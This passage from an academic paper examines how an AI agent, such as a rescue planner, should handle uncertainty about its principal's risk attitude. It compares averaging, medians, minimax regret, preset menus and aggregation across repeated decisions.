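Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues propose training models to be risk averse to protect people from a misaligned model's own aims, whereas Buchak's default is meant to protect the person the agent acts for. The two kinds of caution can also lead to very different choices. An agent with Dhoot and colleagues' target utility function would take a certain $70 over a 50% chance of any sum, however large. An agent at Buchak's limit that valued money linearly would prefer the gamble if the prize exceeded $420.

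If a model trained in this way applied the same attitude to its user's money, it would choose a certain $70 for her over a 50% chance of $1 million. Hardly anyone would consider that within reason. A developer who wants both kinds of caution therefore needs the model to use one risk attitude for its own resources and a separate one when it acts on behalf of others.

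## Choosing one representative attitude or a compromise

An agent that always acts on the most cautious attitude in its set gives the other attitudes no influence over its choice. It could instead act on one attitude that represents the whole set. Its designer might use the midpoint, the median, the attitude most common among users, or an average, perhaps weighted by the probability that each attitude is the principal's. Any of these gives the agent a complete ranking of its options. But the rankings often differ, and the rescue agent's choice between Safe and Risky depends on which method the designer uses.

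### Averaging the risk functions

We can average two attitudes by averaging the values they give to each option, or by averaging their risk functions. The result is the same. If attitude r gets weight λ and attitude s gets weight 1 − λ, then

λREUᵣ + (1 − λ)REUₛ = u₁ + Σ [λr(Pⱼ) + (1 − λ)s(Pⱼ)](uⱼ − uⱼ₋₁)

where the sum runs over every outcome above the worst. The right-hand side is Buchak's formula with the averaged risk function in place of r. The two methods agree because both attitudes count the worst utility in full and apply their weights to the same gains.

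The equal average of the risk functions for k = 1 and k = 2 is r(p) = (p + p²)/2. As before, Risky is worth 10.5 and Safe is worth 10, so the agent chooses Risky.

The averaged function is still risk averse, but it doesn't have the form pᵏ for any k. It matches a k of about 1.26 at a 10% chance, about 1.42 at an even chance, and about 1.50 at a 99% chance. A designer therefore can't summarise the set in a single value of k by averaging the functions.

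An average also can't reverse a unanimous preference, unlike the function that Buchak builds from the lowest weight at each probability.

### Where the middle is

The midpoint of the rescue agent's set depends on how the designer measures caution. If the measure is k, the midpoint is 1.5, and Safe beats Risky by 10 to 9.90. The designer could equally well measure the weight that an attitude gives to an even chance, or ask what gamble would match saving 10 people for certain.

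| Measure of caution | At k = 1 | At k = 2 | Midpoint | Value of Risky there | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exponent k | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 9.9 | Safe |
| Weight on an even chance | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 10.5 | Risky |
| Number saved, at even odds, that matches a sure 10 | 20 | 40 | 30 | 9.3 | Safe |
| Chance of saving 20 that matches a sure 10 | 50% | 70.7% | 60.4% | 10.8 | Risky |

All four measures describe the same attitudes and put them in the same order. They differ only in which attitude lies halfway between the two extremes. A designer will therefore build an agent that chooses Safe if she asks her users about prizes, but one that chooses Risky if she asks them about probabilities.

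Of the possible scales, decision weights have the best argument in their favour. REU is linear in these weights, so an attitude whose weights are halfway between those of two others also gives every plan a value halfway between theirs. The two extremes therefore have equal influence, measured in lives.

This settles the matter if the set contains only k = 1 and k = 2. But the rescue agent's set also contains every attitude in between, and to average them we must choose how to weight them. If we spread the weight evenly over k, Risky is worth about 10.1 on average and beats Safe. If we spread it evenly over the matching prizes from 20 to 40, Risky is worth about 9.7 and loses. The principle of indifference in the philosophy of probability has the same problem. Under this principle, we treat possibilities as equally likely when we have no evidence about them, but what counts as equal treatment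 depends on how we describe the possibilities.

Evidence about how common each attitude is would give the designer a reason to prefer one spread. If the set represents leeway, there may be no fact for such evidence to bear on, and the choice of scale is a convention. She should at least check how much that choice affects the result. For example, if Risky might save 32 people instead of 28, it would beat Safe at all four midpoints in the table.

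### Counting the users

Suppose the company with forty customers has learned all their attitudes. Sixteen of the towns are risk neutral, twelve have k = 1.6 and twelve have k = 2. The company must ship one planner with one attitude.

The most common attitude is neutrality, so a rule that picks the most common attitude leads to Risky. Clatterbuck and colleagues list a version of this rule as a design option, in which the developer matches an AI system to attitudes that are common in the user's part of the population. Here the rule would follow sixteen towns against the wishes of twenty-four. Its result also depends on how the company groups its customers. If the company counted both k = 1.6 and k = 2 as "cautious", caution would be the most common attitude.

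The median town has k = 1.6, so the median attitude leads to Safe. The median has an advantage over the midpoint because it depends only on the order of the attitudes, which is the same on every scale in the table above. In this case it also picks the plan that would beat either alternative in a majority vote. But the median requires the attitudes to be ordered, which may not be possible when risk functions cross.

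The average of the forty attitudes leads to Risky, which is worth about 10.5. Judged by its own attitude, each neutral town gains 4 lives from Risky, while each town with k = 1.6 loses about 0.8 and each town with k = 2 loses 3. Unlike the median, the average takes account of how much each town stands to gain or lose. I expect a company that sees itself as serving the majority to prefer the median, and one that wants the best total result to prefer the average.

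### Uncertainty about the right attitude

Now suppose the agent acts for one principal and gives probability q to her having k = 2 and 1 − q to her being neutral. On the weighted average, Risky is worth 14 − 7q, so the agent chooses it if q is below 4/7. Comparing expected shortfalls gave the same threshold. The designer doesn't need to choose a scale, because the weights come from evidence about the principal.

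Delage and Li (2015), in *Minimizing risk exposure when the choice of a risk measure is ambiguous*, credit Chajewska and colleagues with an early version of this idea, which represents what we know of someone's preferences as a probability distribution, but they prefer the worst case. Dietrich and Jabarian (2021), in *Decision Under Normative Uncertainty*, give the general theory. Their agent is unsure which of several valuations, each assigning a number to every option, is correct. Their examples include valuations that differ only in their degree of risk aversion. The usual rule, which they call Standard Expectationalism, multiplies an option's value on each valuation by the probability that the valuation is correct and adds up the results.

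They show that "expected value" can mean several other things here. Suppose the agent divides its confidence equally between two valuations, both risk averse. Option 1 leads to an outcome worth 4 on one valuation and 0 on the other. Option 2 has an even chance of an outcome worth 4 on both valuations or one worth 0 on both. Option 2 is worth 1 on each valuation, as it would be for an agent with k = 2. Both options give the agent an even chance of 4 or 0, but the uncertainty is about values in Option 1 and about facts in Option 2.

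| Version | Option 1 | Option 2 | Kind of risk it penalises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2 | 1 | about facts |
| Ex-Post | 2 | 2 | none |
| Ex-Ante | 1 | 1 | both |
| Reverse | 1 | 2 | about values |

The versions differ in what the agent evaluates before averaging. In Standard Expectationalism, the agent evaluates the option under each valuation, while in the Ex-Post version it evaluates only final outcomes. In the Ex-Ante version, it first combines both kinds of uncertainty into one gamble and then evaluates that gamble under each valuation. In the Reverse version, it holds the outcome fixed and treats the uncertainty about its value as the gamble. Dietrich and Jabarian prove that all versions give the same result in every case only if the agent is certain that the correct valuation is an expected-utility one.

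For the rescue agent, these four versions reduce to two. A neutral principal and a cautious one value every outcome the same and disagree only about gambles, so the agent has no uncertainty about outcome values to penalise. The Standard and Ex-Ante versions both give the average REU. The Ex-Post and Reverse versions both give the expected number of lives saved. These two recommend Risky even when the agent is certain its principal has k = 2, so an agent that is supposed to respect risk attitudes can't use either of them.

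### The regress

The agent is unsure whether Risky is worth 14 or 7, and averaging the two values treats this uncertainty just as a risk-neutral agent treats an even gamble. Someone who thinks caution may be correct could reasonably ask why the agent should be risk-neutral here.

In *Decision Under Normative Uncertainty*, an earlier version of their article, Dietrich and Jabarian (2018) conditionally defend a theory that derives its attitude to every kind of risk from the agent's beliefs about which attitude is right. This is straightforward if the agent is certain that a particular degree of caution is right. In the 2021 version, they set aside the case of an agent that is undecided between caution and neutrality. That agent's beliefs don't supply a single attitude, so it also needs an attitude to its uncertainty about attitudes, and it may be uncertain about that one too.

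With equal probabilities, Risky amounts to an even gamble between 14 and 7. This gamble is worth 10.5 under a neutral attitude, which is more than Safe, but 8.75 under k = 2, which is less. If the agent is again undecided, it faces an even gamble between 10.5 and 8.75. That gamble is worth about 9.6 under neutrality and about 9.2 under k = 2, so Safe is now better under both.

The regress is fairly harmless in this case. The gap between the two values shrinks to a quarter of its size at each step, from 7 to 1.75 to about 0.44, and both values approach 9⅓. An agent that takes the regress to its limit should therefore choose Safe. More generally, if the agent gives caution the same probability q at every step, each gap is q(1 − q) times the last, so the values always converge. The agent then chooses Safe when q is above about 43%, compared with 57% with a single average.

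This calculation assumes that the same two attitudes and the same probabilities apply at every step, and it isn't clear that they should. A cautious principal worries that nobody will be saved. The gamble between 14 and 7 doesn't make that more likely, because these are two evaluations of the same plan, which saves either 28 people or none under both evaluations. If the agent's only concern is to serve her, there is a decent case for averaging once and stopping.

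If a developer loses customers or faces complaints whenever her product misjudges someone's risk attitude, a mismatch is bad for her, and she can be cautious about it. Clatterbuck and colleagues observe in a note that a person can be risk averse or risk seeking in choosing which risk attitude to follow. The worst-case rule is an extreme form of caution about which attitude to follow, because it values a plan at 7 no matter how improbable the attitude that gives it that value.

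### Minimax regret

An agent can also compromise without choosing a representative attitude or assigning probabilities to the attitudes. With minimax regret, it measures how far each plan falls short of the best available plan under each attitude, and chooses the plan whose largest shortfall is smallest.

| Plan | Shortfall at k = 1 | Shortfall at k = 2 | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 4 | 0 | 4 |
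| Middle | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Risky | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The attitudes between k = 1 and k = 2 don't increase any of the largest shortfalls. The agent therefore chooses Middle, even though it isn't the best option under any of the attitudes or any average of them.

Nakharutai, Destercke and Troffaes (2024), in *Regret-Based Budgeted Decision Rules Under Severe Uncertainty*, define minimax regret for sets of probability functions. An option's worst regret is the most that the agent could expect to gain by exchanging it for another. In their example with five options, maximality permits four, whose worst regrets are 4, 4, 6 and 3, and minimax regret selects the one with a worst regret of 3. They prove that minimax regret always selects an option that maximality permits.

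The proof for a single choice carries over to risk functions. If some plan were better than the chosen one on every attitude, its shortfalls would all be smaller, and the agent would have chosen it instead. Nakharutai and colleagues subtract one option's payoffs from another's and take the expected value of the result. With a cautious risk function, this can differ from subtracting one option's REU from the other's. Only the difference in REU measures how much worse a plan is on a given attitude, so the definition of a shortfall needs to use it.

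Middle makes more sense for two residents who disagree than for an agent that doesn't know its one principal's attitude. If that agent chooses Middle, it gives up at least 0.29 of a life in expectation to avoid a larger mismatch.

Both the rule and any average compare shortfalls on different attitudes. Dietrich and Jabarian call such comparisons "strong and debatable", though easier to justify between theories of a similar type. Risk attitudes are about as similar as theories can be, because they agree about the value of every sure outcome. Delage and Li use this kind of agreement to put different measures of financial risk on a common scale. An investment's score on each measure is the sure sum that is equally risky by that measure. They must assume that adding the same sure sum to two investments never changes which is riskier. REU satisfies the corresponding condition in the rescue case: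 if every outcome of a plan saves 5 more people, the plan's value rises by 5 at every k.

One could still object that a shortfall of one life matters more to a cautious principal. Middle remains the choice over a wide range of weights, as long as a life at k = 2 counts for between two-thirds and twice as much as a life at k = 1. The average is more sensitive to scaling. If we rescale the attitudes so that the gap between the best and worst plans is the same for each, the agent switches to Safe when the probability of caution reaches 1/2 instead of 4/7.

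More troublingly, minimax regret can make the choice between two plans depend on whether a third is available. Suppose again that Safe needs a boat, and that the boat breaks down. Middle's largest shortfall is still 2, but Risky's falls from 3 to 1, because the best remaining plan for a cautious principal is Middle, worth 8. The agent switches from Middle to Risky, even though it wasn't going to choose Safe. It would also choose Risky if the only alternative were Safe, because Risky's largest shortfall would be 3 and Safe's would be 4. So the agent chooses Risky over either of the other plans in a pair, but chooses Middle when all three are available.

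Defenders of the rule can say that a complaint depends on what else the agent could have done. For example, a cautious resident has a stronger complaint against Risky when the agent could have saved 10 people for certain. This defence seems right for two residents with known attitudes, but it is poor if the set represents leeway, because then nobody has a complaint that the agent needs to minimise. An agent that acts on one representative attitude avoids the problem, since the value of each plan doesn't depend on the other plans.

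### A menu of preset profiles

Nakharutai and colleagues designed their rules to select a short list of options. They note that the best list of two need not include the best single option. Applied to the rescue plans, their rule selects Middle if it may keep only one plan, but Safe and Risky if it may keep two. A compromise is much more useful when everyone must have the same thing than when people can choose between two.

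In the off-the-shelf model, the developer sets an AI tool's risk attitude, but users have some control because they can choose between tools with different attitudes. Clatterbuck and colleagues contrast this with the proxy model, in which an AI system takes the risks that its user would take.

Whether an assistant should be modeled as a tool or a proxy depends partly on why risk attitudes matter. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a cautious client whose adviser makes a wild bet with her retirement savings and happens to win. If her caution was only a strategy for getting money, she has lost nothing she values. If she cares about the risks themselves, the adviser has deprived her of something even though she is richer. The tool model fits the first view of her caution, and the proxy model fits the second. An assistant that sends emails in its user's name is also more like a proxy, because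 other people will assume its decisions are the user's.

Their example of an off-the-shelf menu is a set of retirement portfolios, with the broker Charles Schwab's figures for hypothetical performance between 1970 and 2014. The conservative portfolio held 30% in stocks and turned $10,000 into about $390,000, with a maximum loss of 14%. The aggressive one held 80% in stocks and reached about $892,000, with a maximum loss of 44.4%. A moderate portfolio fell in between. These figures show an investor roughly how much money caution costs, without requiring any knowledge of risk functions. The experts also limit the range by including no portfolio that is all stocks or all bonds.

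Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that developers of an AI travel assistant report how often each version's users miss flights, how long they wait in airports and what they pay. They point out that such records are easier to compile for preset profiles than for proxies, each of which has its own user's attitude. A new product will have little to report at first.

A menu of only two options can do well. Suppose the company offers one rescue planner that gives an even chance a weight of 0.3125 (k of about 1.68) and chooses Safe, and another that gives it a weight of 0.4375 (k of about 1.19) and chooses Risky. If every town buys the planner whose weight is closer to its own, the worst-served towns are those with k just above 1.415, which get Safe when they would slightly prefer Risky. They lose at most half a life. With a single planner, some town could lose 2 lives even under Middle. The company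 also needs to know very little about each town, which helps because individual attitudes are hard to measure.

The result depends on towns differing along one dimension. If one town is wary of fifty-fifty gambles and another of small chances of disaster, there may be no planner on a scale from cautious to bold who suits both. Clatterbuck and colleagues acknowledge that a menu will usually be too coarse to capture individual differences. One remedy they list is to vary a tool's attitude with the stakes and the kind of decision, so that a financial assistant is more cautious than one that books restaurants. Another is to move the default partway towards the user's attitude, for example from neutrality to slight caution.

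Neither remedy helps people who must share one decision. The residents of a town can't each buy a different rescue plan for the same accident, so even with a menu, they still have to settle their disagreement when the town picks a planner. Customers who never look at the menu will get the developer's default profile, which she has to choose by one of the rules above.

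## Single decisions and many similar decisions

A company that sells one rescue planner to forty towns chooses the planner's risk attitude once, and that choice determines what the planner does at every accident. Any one town may face only one such accident. Whether the planner should act for the town or for the company is what Thoma calls the moral proxy problem. Her low-level agents are the people who would otherwise make the individual choice, such as a car's owner or a local rescue service. Her high-level agents, such as designers or regulators, can control many machines at once. A proxy for a low-level agent treats each accident as a separate decision, while a proxy for a high-level agent considers the combined results of all of them.

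For many ethical questions, it may not matter whether we assess decisions one at a time or together, because a reasonable answer to one dilemma seems equally reasonable for a thousand. Thoma argues that when risk is involved, this choice can change which design is right for an agent, even when the cases don't affect one another.

### A hundred rescues and 100,000 lane changes

Suppose a designer must choose the same option for 100 independent cases of Thoma's rescue choice (one life for certain or a 50% chance of three). Always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people. Always gambling saves 150 on average, with about a 0.04% chance of saving fewer than 100 (Thoma puts it below 0.5%). She thinks it would be unreasonable to insist on the certain rescue here.

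She imagines the lane-changing case occurring 100,000 times. If the cars always stay in lane, the expected number of deaths is 300, with a tiny chance of fewer than 250. If they always change lanes, the expected number is 200, with about a 0.7% chance of more than 250. She concludes that an agent acting for a designer or regulator should be risk neutral in each choice, because this almost certainly leads to better results overall.

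The lane example adds less than it seems to, because with r(p) = pᵏ, moderately cautious attitudes already favour changing lanes in a single case, so there is no disagreement for repetition to remove. The rescue example depends on the gamble's large advantage. In Thoma's other version, with a 34% chance of saving three, 100 gambles save 102 people on average and have about a 46% chance of saving fewer than 100. The designer would need far more cases to be nearly certain of a better result.

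The near-certainty of a good outcome may not persuade a cautious person. Zhao points out in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that risk aversion is a tendency to give unlikely bad outcomes extra weight, so telling her that they are unlikely begs the question. A better argument would show that her own attitude to risk favours the gambles when she considers them together.

### When the whole set agrees

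When r(p) = p² (k = 2), a plan's REU is the average of the worse result from two independent attempts, because if one attempt reaches some level with probability p, both reach it with probability p². Risky saves 28 people in both attempts a quarter of the time, so its REU is 28/4 = 7.

The worse of two results is their average minus half the gap between them. REU at k = 2 is therefore the expected value minus half the average gap between two independent attempts. For a single Risky plan, the expected value and the average gap are both 14. For four independent Risky plans, the expected value is 56, but the average gap is only about 30.6 because successes in some cases tend to offset failures in others, so the REU is about 40.7.

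Now suppose the rescue agent must follow the same plan in every case.

| Number of cases | Safe at k = 2 | Middle at k = 2 | Risky at k = 2 | k above which Safe beats Risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 7 | 1.49 |
| 2 | 20 | 18 | 17.5 | 1.68 |
| 3 | 30 | 28.5 | 28.9 | 1.87 |
| 4 | 40 | 39.25 | 40.7 | 2.07 |

With three cases, Risky beats Middle on every attitude from k = 1 to k = 2, but the attitudes disagree about Risky and Safe. With four cases, every attitude ranks Risky first. Mixing the plans, for example by choosing Risky three times and Safe once, doesn't help even at k = 2.

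All the rules discussed so far then require Risky. It is the only policy that maximality and E-admissibility permit, it has the highest value on the most cautious attitude, and its largest shortfall is zero. Although the set of attitudes doesn't determine a single choice, it does determine the policy, so a designer who evaluates whole policies may never need to choose between the rules.

An agent that follows the most-cautious rule reverses its choice when it groups the cases differently. It chooses Safe in each of four accidents if it considers them separately, and Risky in all four if it considers them together. With seven accidents, it could choose Safe for the first three and Risky for the other four if it grouped them that way. A designer who wants a cautious default must therefore specify which decisions the agent evaluates together, as well as the limit on k.

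Agreement also depends on how wide the set is. At Buchak's suggested limit, a k of about 2.6, it takes seven cases for Risky to beat Safe. If the set contains every risk-averse attitude, no number of cases is enough, because a long series of Risky plans could still save nobody, and some attitudes in the set give that possibility almost all the weight.

Wilkinson proves a general result for a single risk attitude in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* If one option has a higher expected value than another, then on any continuous risk function, enough independent repetitions of the first have a higher REU than the same number of repetitions of the second. The number needed can be very large. At k = 2, Thoma's 34% gamble has a higher REU than the certain rescue only after about 1,600 cases. Even then, the series of gambles has more than a one-in-four chance of saving fewer people, so a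 series can have the higher REU well before a good result is nearly certain.

### Samuelson's colleague

The economist Paul Samuelson thought that people who reason from the long run often commit a fallacy. In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), he describes offering colleagues at lunch a bet on a coin toss, to win $200 or lose $100. One of them refused a single bet but said he would accept a hundred. The hundred bets have an expected gain of $5,000 and a very small chance of an overall loss.

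The Economist's *When does the case for long-term investment make sense?* gives a simple version of Samuelson's objection. After 99 bets, the colleague faces a single bet, which he dislikes, so he should refuse it. The 99th bet is then the last, and he should refuse that too. The same reasoning eliminates every bet back to the first. Samuelson proved that an expected utility maximiser must refuse the whole series if she would refuse a single bet at every level of wealth she might reach along the way.

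That condition is demanding, because someone who would refuse the bet today might accept it if she were $10,000 richer. Ross's *Adding Risks* (1999) shows that accepting a long series of good bets is consistent with expected utility theory and quite common under it.

Thoma's *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* (2019) defends the colleague even if he would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth. His preferences seem sensible, and REU can accommodate them. If he values money linearly and has k = 2, one bet is worth −$25 to him, but any series of three or more has a positive value. A hundred are worth about $4,155. (The paper gives a slightly lower figure, $4,004.56.)

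Samuelson's argument fails for this colleague at the step from refusing the last bet to leaving it out of the plan. Once he knows how the first 99 bets turned out, the hundredth is worth −$25 to him, so he would rather refuse it. Before any coin lands, adding a hundredth bet raises the value of the series by about $46, since a win might make up for losses elsewhere. He can therefore consistently prefer a plan of 100 bets to a plan of 99, even though he knows he won't want the last bet when the time comes.

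Thoma then turns this into an objection to Buchak's theory. We rarely accept a hundred gambles at once, but we take similar ones throughout our lives. She mentions choosing between a bicycle and an unreliable train, or between a dull restaurant and an unpredictable one. Philosophers call an agent resolute if she makes the plan she prefers at the outset and sticks to it. If a resolute agent's plan covers all the small risks in her life, she will treat them almost exactly as an expected utility maximiser would. Samuelson's colleague probably took worse gambles than the one he refused every day, by holding some of his retirement savings in stocks.

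Buchak's defenders could let people plan over shorter periods or depart from their plans. But then someone with k = 2 might accept every bet, refuse every bet or accept only some of them. Thoma argues that the risk function would no longer describe a stable attitude to risk or give much guidance. The problem is just as serious for an agent with a set of risk functions, since limits on k alone don't determine whether it should take a small gamble.

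Her argument is strongest for small, frequent risks. Wilkinson objects that the most important decisions may be rare and have much higher stakes than the rest, like Harry Truman's decision whether to use nuclear weapons. Suppose the rescue agent handles four ordinary accidents and one disaster, where it can save 1,000 people for certain or take an even chance of saving 2,800. At k = 2, the gamble alone is worth 700 lives, 300 fewer than the certain rescue, and the ordinary accidents can add at most 112. A theory that differs from expected utility only in decisions like this one therefore still differs from it in the most important decisions.

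### Where aggregation fails

The argument from repeated cases works only if their results are largely independent. If a single coin toss decides all four Risky plans, they save either 112 people or nobody. At k = 2 this gamble is worth 28, compared with 40 for Safe, and the attitudes disagree exactly as they did about one case. Copies of the same software could easily share a fault that makes their plans fail together.

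Some correlation between cases is tolerable. Suppose a common fault has probability c and would make every Risky plan fail, while each plan's overall chance of success remains 50%. Over a very large number of cases, Risky is worth about 14(1 − c) lives per case at k = 2, so it beats Safe as long as c is below 2/7, or about 29%. If c is higher, adding cases won't make the attitudes agree.

Losses that end the series are a separate problem. Suppose a failed Risky plan destroys the town's only rescue team, so nobody can be saved afterwards. Always choosing Risky over four accidents then saves only 26.25 people on average, and even a risk-neutral agent would rather always choose Safe. It would do better still to choose Safe three times and Risky at the last accident, which saves 44 on average. A gambler who runs out of money also has to stop. *Samuelson's fallacy of large numbers with decreasing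 absolute risk aversion* shows that, for expected utility maximisers who become less risk averse as they get richer, the wealth they need before they will accept a series of favourable gambles rises with the length of the series.

Who bears each risk also matters. Samuelson's colleague collects every win and pays every loss, so one toss can make up for another, but a town where Risky fails gains nothing from a success elsewhere. If four towns each have k = 2 and one accident, each prefers Safe, while a national service that applies the same attitude to the total prefers Risky. Thoma stresses that this isn't a collective action problem, in which everyone would welcome a common rule. The designer's policy doesn't change the outcomes or probabilities at any one accident, so a town that cares only about its own residents has no reason to accept a gamble it dislikes.

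Pooling can remove the conflict when the benefits can be shared, as money can, but towns can't share rescued people in this way. Suppose four investors with k = 2 each hold an independent investment that pays $28 or nothing, with even odds. Alone, each would prefer a sure $10. If they share the returns equally, each share is worth about $10.17 to its holder, so they all prefer the investments.

The people who need rescuing may not want the cautious plan that their town prefers. Suppose 28 people are trapped, and chance determines which 10 the team reaches under Safe. Each person then has about a 36% chance of being saved under Safe and a 50% chance under Risky. Each faces only two possible outcomes, living or dying, so the higher chance of living is better under every risk function. All 28 would therefore choose Risky, even at a single accident. This argument doesn't apply if the victims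 know whom each plan would save, as in Thoma's example, where the person at the first accident loses a rescue that was certain. But when nobody knows, it is hard to defend a cautious choice as respecting the victims' attitudes to risk.

### The case for each level

Thoma doesn't think either level is right in general, but she argues that a designer has to pick one. The designer can't program the planner without knowing whether to solve the town's problem or her own.

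One reason to act for the user is that reasonable people disagree about risk, which favors letting them decide for themselves. Users are also more directly involved. They decide to deploy the machine, their own lives may be at stake, and they may see an accident and have to live with the memory. Feeling responsible for a gamble they would have refused and couldn't prevent is a considerable burden.

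Thoma points out that designers settle many choices at once, which is a reason to evaluate those choices together. To build a cautious proxy for each user, designers would have to ignore the combined outcome they can foresee, which might include many avoidable deaths. But if they choose based on the combined outcome, companies or governments gain control over decisions that individuals used to make.

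Zhao argues that even individuals should take the wider view when they make moral decisions. If everyone who faces a risky rescue cares about the total number saved, almost all of them would prefer that everyone maximise expected value. He thinks each should then follow that rule, because someone who exempts herself claims an unjustified privilege. He sets aside cases where an option would violate someone's rights by imposing a risk of harm, so his argument may not apply to lane changing.

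The rescue plans offer some support for his view. Suppose four services with k = 2 each handle one accident, and each cares about the combined total. If the other three choose Safe, the fourth should too, because the total is worth 40 to it with Safe and 37 with Risky. But if at least one of the others chooses Risky, the fourth should as well. So a service that cares equally about everyone may have reason to gamble even if no designer controls the others, but one that answers only to its own town doesn't have this reason.

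### Who answers for the result

Thoma argues that anyone who will be held responsible for a choice has some claim to have it framed from her own point of view. If designers build cautious cars because users want them, and these cars almost certainly cause more deaths in total than risk-neutral cars would, it seems unfair to hold the designers responsible for the total. If they build risk-neutral cars, it seems unfair to blame a user when her car takes a risk and saves nobody. Thoma thinks this is a problem for the popular view that designers and users share responsibility for what artificial agents do.

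The law can hold users liable even when they had no control over the design. Thoma notes that German law does this for damage caused by parking distance control systems. She also reports Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin's argument that it would be unfair to hold individual owners responsible for crashes, because luck partly determines whose car ends up in a dangerous situation. They propose that all users share the responsibility. Thoma adds that the company could bear it instead, which would fit a design that aims at the best total outcome.

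Her objection to shared responsibility seems too strong, though. The designer and the user make different decisions, and each can be responsible for her own. The company chooses the planner's risk attitude and decides whether to aim at the total, while the town decides whether to use the planner. Thoma herself allows that who is responsible for a choice can be a separate issue from whose point of view it is framed from. A designer might follow her best estimate of what users want without giving them any control. She would then still bear most of the responsibility, even though she had framed each choice from the user's point of view.

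What the town knew also matters. If the company told the town that the planner would always choose Risky, and that this could mean saving nobody at the town's only accident, the town shares responsibility for accepting that policy. If the company described the planner only as "safe", the town can fairly say it never agreed to the gamble.

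## How predictable each rule makes the agent

A company can tell a town how its rescue planner will behave only if the decision rule selects one plan and the software follows that rule. To keep the planner predictable, the selection also shouldn't change when someone adds an option, describes the same options differently or slightly adjusts the permissible set.

### When a rule permits several plans

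When the options are Safe, Middle and Risky, most of the rules select one plan, but E-admissibility permits Safe and Risky, and maximality permits all three. If a town's planner follows either of these two rules, the town can be sure it won't get a plan that is worse than another on every permissible attitude, but it can't tell whether it will get 10 certain rescues or an even chance of no rescues.

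To get a single answer, the designer has to add a rule for choosing among unranked plans (usually called a tie-breaking rule, although the plans aren't equally good). The planner could choose at random. If it tosses a fair coin between Safe and Risky, the company can predict that each plan will be used in about half of a large number of accidents, but a town with one accident can't predict which plan it will get. The coin also adds risk, which at k = 2 makes the toss worth even less than Risky, so a cautious town would rather get Risky for certain, even though it likes that plan least. An agent that follows E-admissibility and tosses a fair coin also passes over Middle for a lottery that no attitude prefers to Middle.

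A fixed order makes the agent more predictable. The company might publish a list that ranks Safe above Risky, though the list wouldn't rank a new kind of plan. If the planner instead takes whichever permitted plan comes first in its input, the choice depends on whoever wrote the input.

The agent could also keep to its current course unless an alternative is better on every attitude. If it is carrying out Safe, it switches to an even chance of saving more people only if the gamble could save more than 40. If it is carrying out Risky, it switches to a certain rescue only if that would save more than 14. This stops the planner from turning a helicopter around for a reason that only some attitudes support. But two planners with the same set and the same options can act differently, and nobody can predict either one without knowing its history. The agent also needs another rule for its first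 choice.

### Levi's security test

Isaac Levi proposed breaking ties by security, which means choosing the permitted option whose worst outcome is best. The rescue agent would choose Safe, since its worst outcome is 10 rescues, compared with 4 for Middle and none for Risky.

Katie Steele discusses this proposal in *Distinguishing indeterminate belief from "risk-averse" preferences*, which is about the Ellsberg paradox. In the paradox, people favour bets with known odds over bets with unknown odds, in a pattern that no single probability function can explain. A set of probability functions makes their choices permissible, but doesn't explain why they have a definite preference. Levi explains the preference by saying that they use security to break ties, which he considers innocuous. Steele finds a two-stage rule of this kind very plausible, but argues that it departs further from expected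 utility theory than leaving some options unranked does.

Security raises an extra worry with risk attitudes, because it is itself a cautious consideration and might bring back the single cautious attitude that the set was meant to avoid. This happens in choices between a certain rescue and a gamble, where the agent acts just as it would if k = 2 were its only attitude.

Choices between two gambles are another matter. Suppose the agent has these plans:

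| Plan | Value at k = 1 | Value at k = 2 | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold: an even chance of saving 30 or 1 | 15.5 | 8.25 | 1 |
| Steady: a 95% chance of saving 13, otherwise nobody | 12.35 | 11.73 | 0 |
| Certain: save 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The ranking of Bold and Steady depends on the attitude, so the agent compares their worst outcomes and chooses Bold, even though Steady is better on the most cautious attitude. Steady is better than Certain on every attitude, so the agent chooses Steady. The ranking of Certain and Bold also depends on the attitude, so the agent chooses Certain, which has the better worst outcome. These pairwise choices form a cycle.

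No single risk attitude produces this cycle, so the tie-break doesn't make the agent act as if it had one. But Steele's verdict looks right here too, because an agent whose choices cycle has given up more than one that leaves some plans unranked. The designer could avoid the cycle by breaking ties with one attitude from the set, but the agent would then act on that attitude alone.

### Added options and shifted limits

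The security test also makes the agent's choice depend on a plan it doesn't take. When Bold, Steady and Certain are all available, Steady rules out Certain, and the agent then chooses Bold over Steady. If Steady becomes unavailable, the agent switches from Bold to Certain.

Maximality and E-admissibility don't cause this by themselves. Under both rules, adding a plan can make an old one impermissible, as when Middle drops out under E-admissibility, but removing a plan never does. The most-cautious rule, the worst-case rule and a representative attitude are more stable because they give each plan a value that doesn't depend on the other plans. A new plan therefore changes the choice only if the agent takes it. Minimax regret lacks this stability, as in the broken boat example.

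The outcome of a random tie-break depends on how the planner counts the options. Suppose the agent can carry out Safe with either a red boat or a blue one, and the planner treats these as two plans. If every plan permitted under E-admissibility has an equal chance, the probability of Safe rises from a half to two-thirds. The designer can prevent this by counting plans with identical prospects as one.

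Small changes to the limits of the set matter much more under some rules than others. Suppose again that the agent can either save 10 people for certain or take a gamble with an even chance of saving a larger number or nobody. The table shows how large that number must be before the agent gambles, if the set starts at k = 1 and ends at one of three upper limits, the last of which is the one Buchak suggests.

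| Rule | Limit of 2 | Limit of 2.1 | Limit of about 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most-cautious or worst-case | 40 | 42.9 | 60 |
| Midpoint of k | 28.3 | 29.3 | 34.6 |
| Equal average of the two extremes, or minimax regret | 26.7 | 27.3 | 30 |

Maximality and E-admissibility permit either choice when the prize is between 20 and the figure in the top row. Raising the limit only adds to the choices the agent may make. But if security breaks the ties, the agent's choices here change with the limit exactly as they do under the most-cautious rule.

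A town that knows the limit can predict exactly what the agent will do under the most-cautious rule, but its choices depend only on that limit. Moving the limit from 2 to Buchak's figure raises the required prize by half under this rule, and by only an eighth under the equal average. The median is steadier still, and among the company's forty towns it would stay at k = 1.6 even if the twelve most cautious became far more cautious. A designer who knows most people's attitudes to risk, but isn't sure how extreme a reasonable person's can be, therefore has some reason to prefer the median.

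### How steady language models are

A program that calculates REU from a list of options will follow its rule. But many current agents are language models, and developers influence their risk attitudes through training and instructions.

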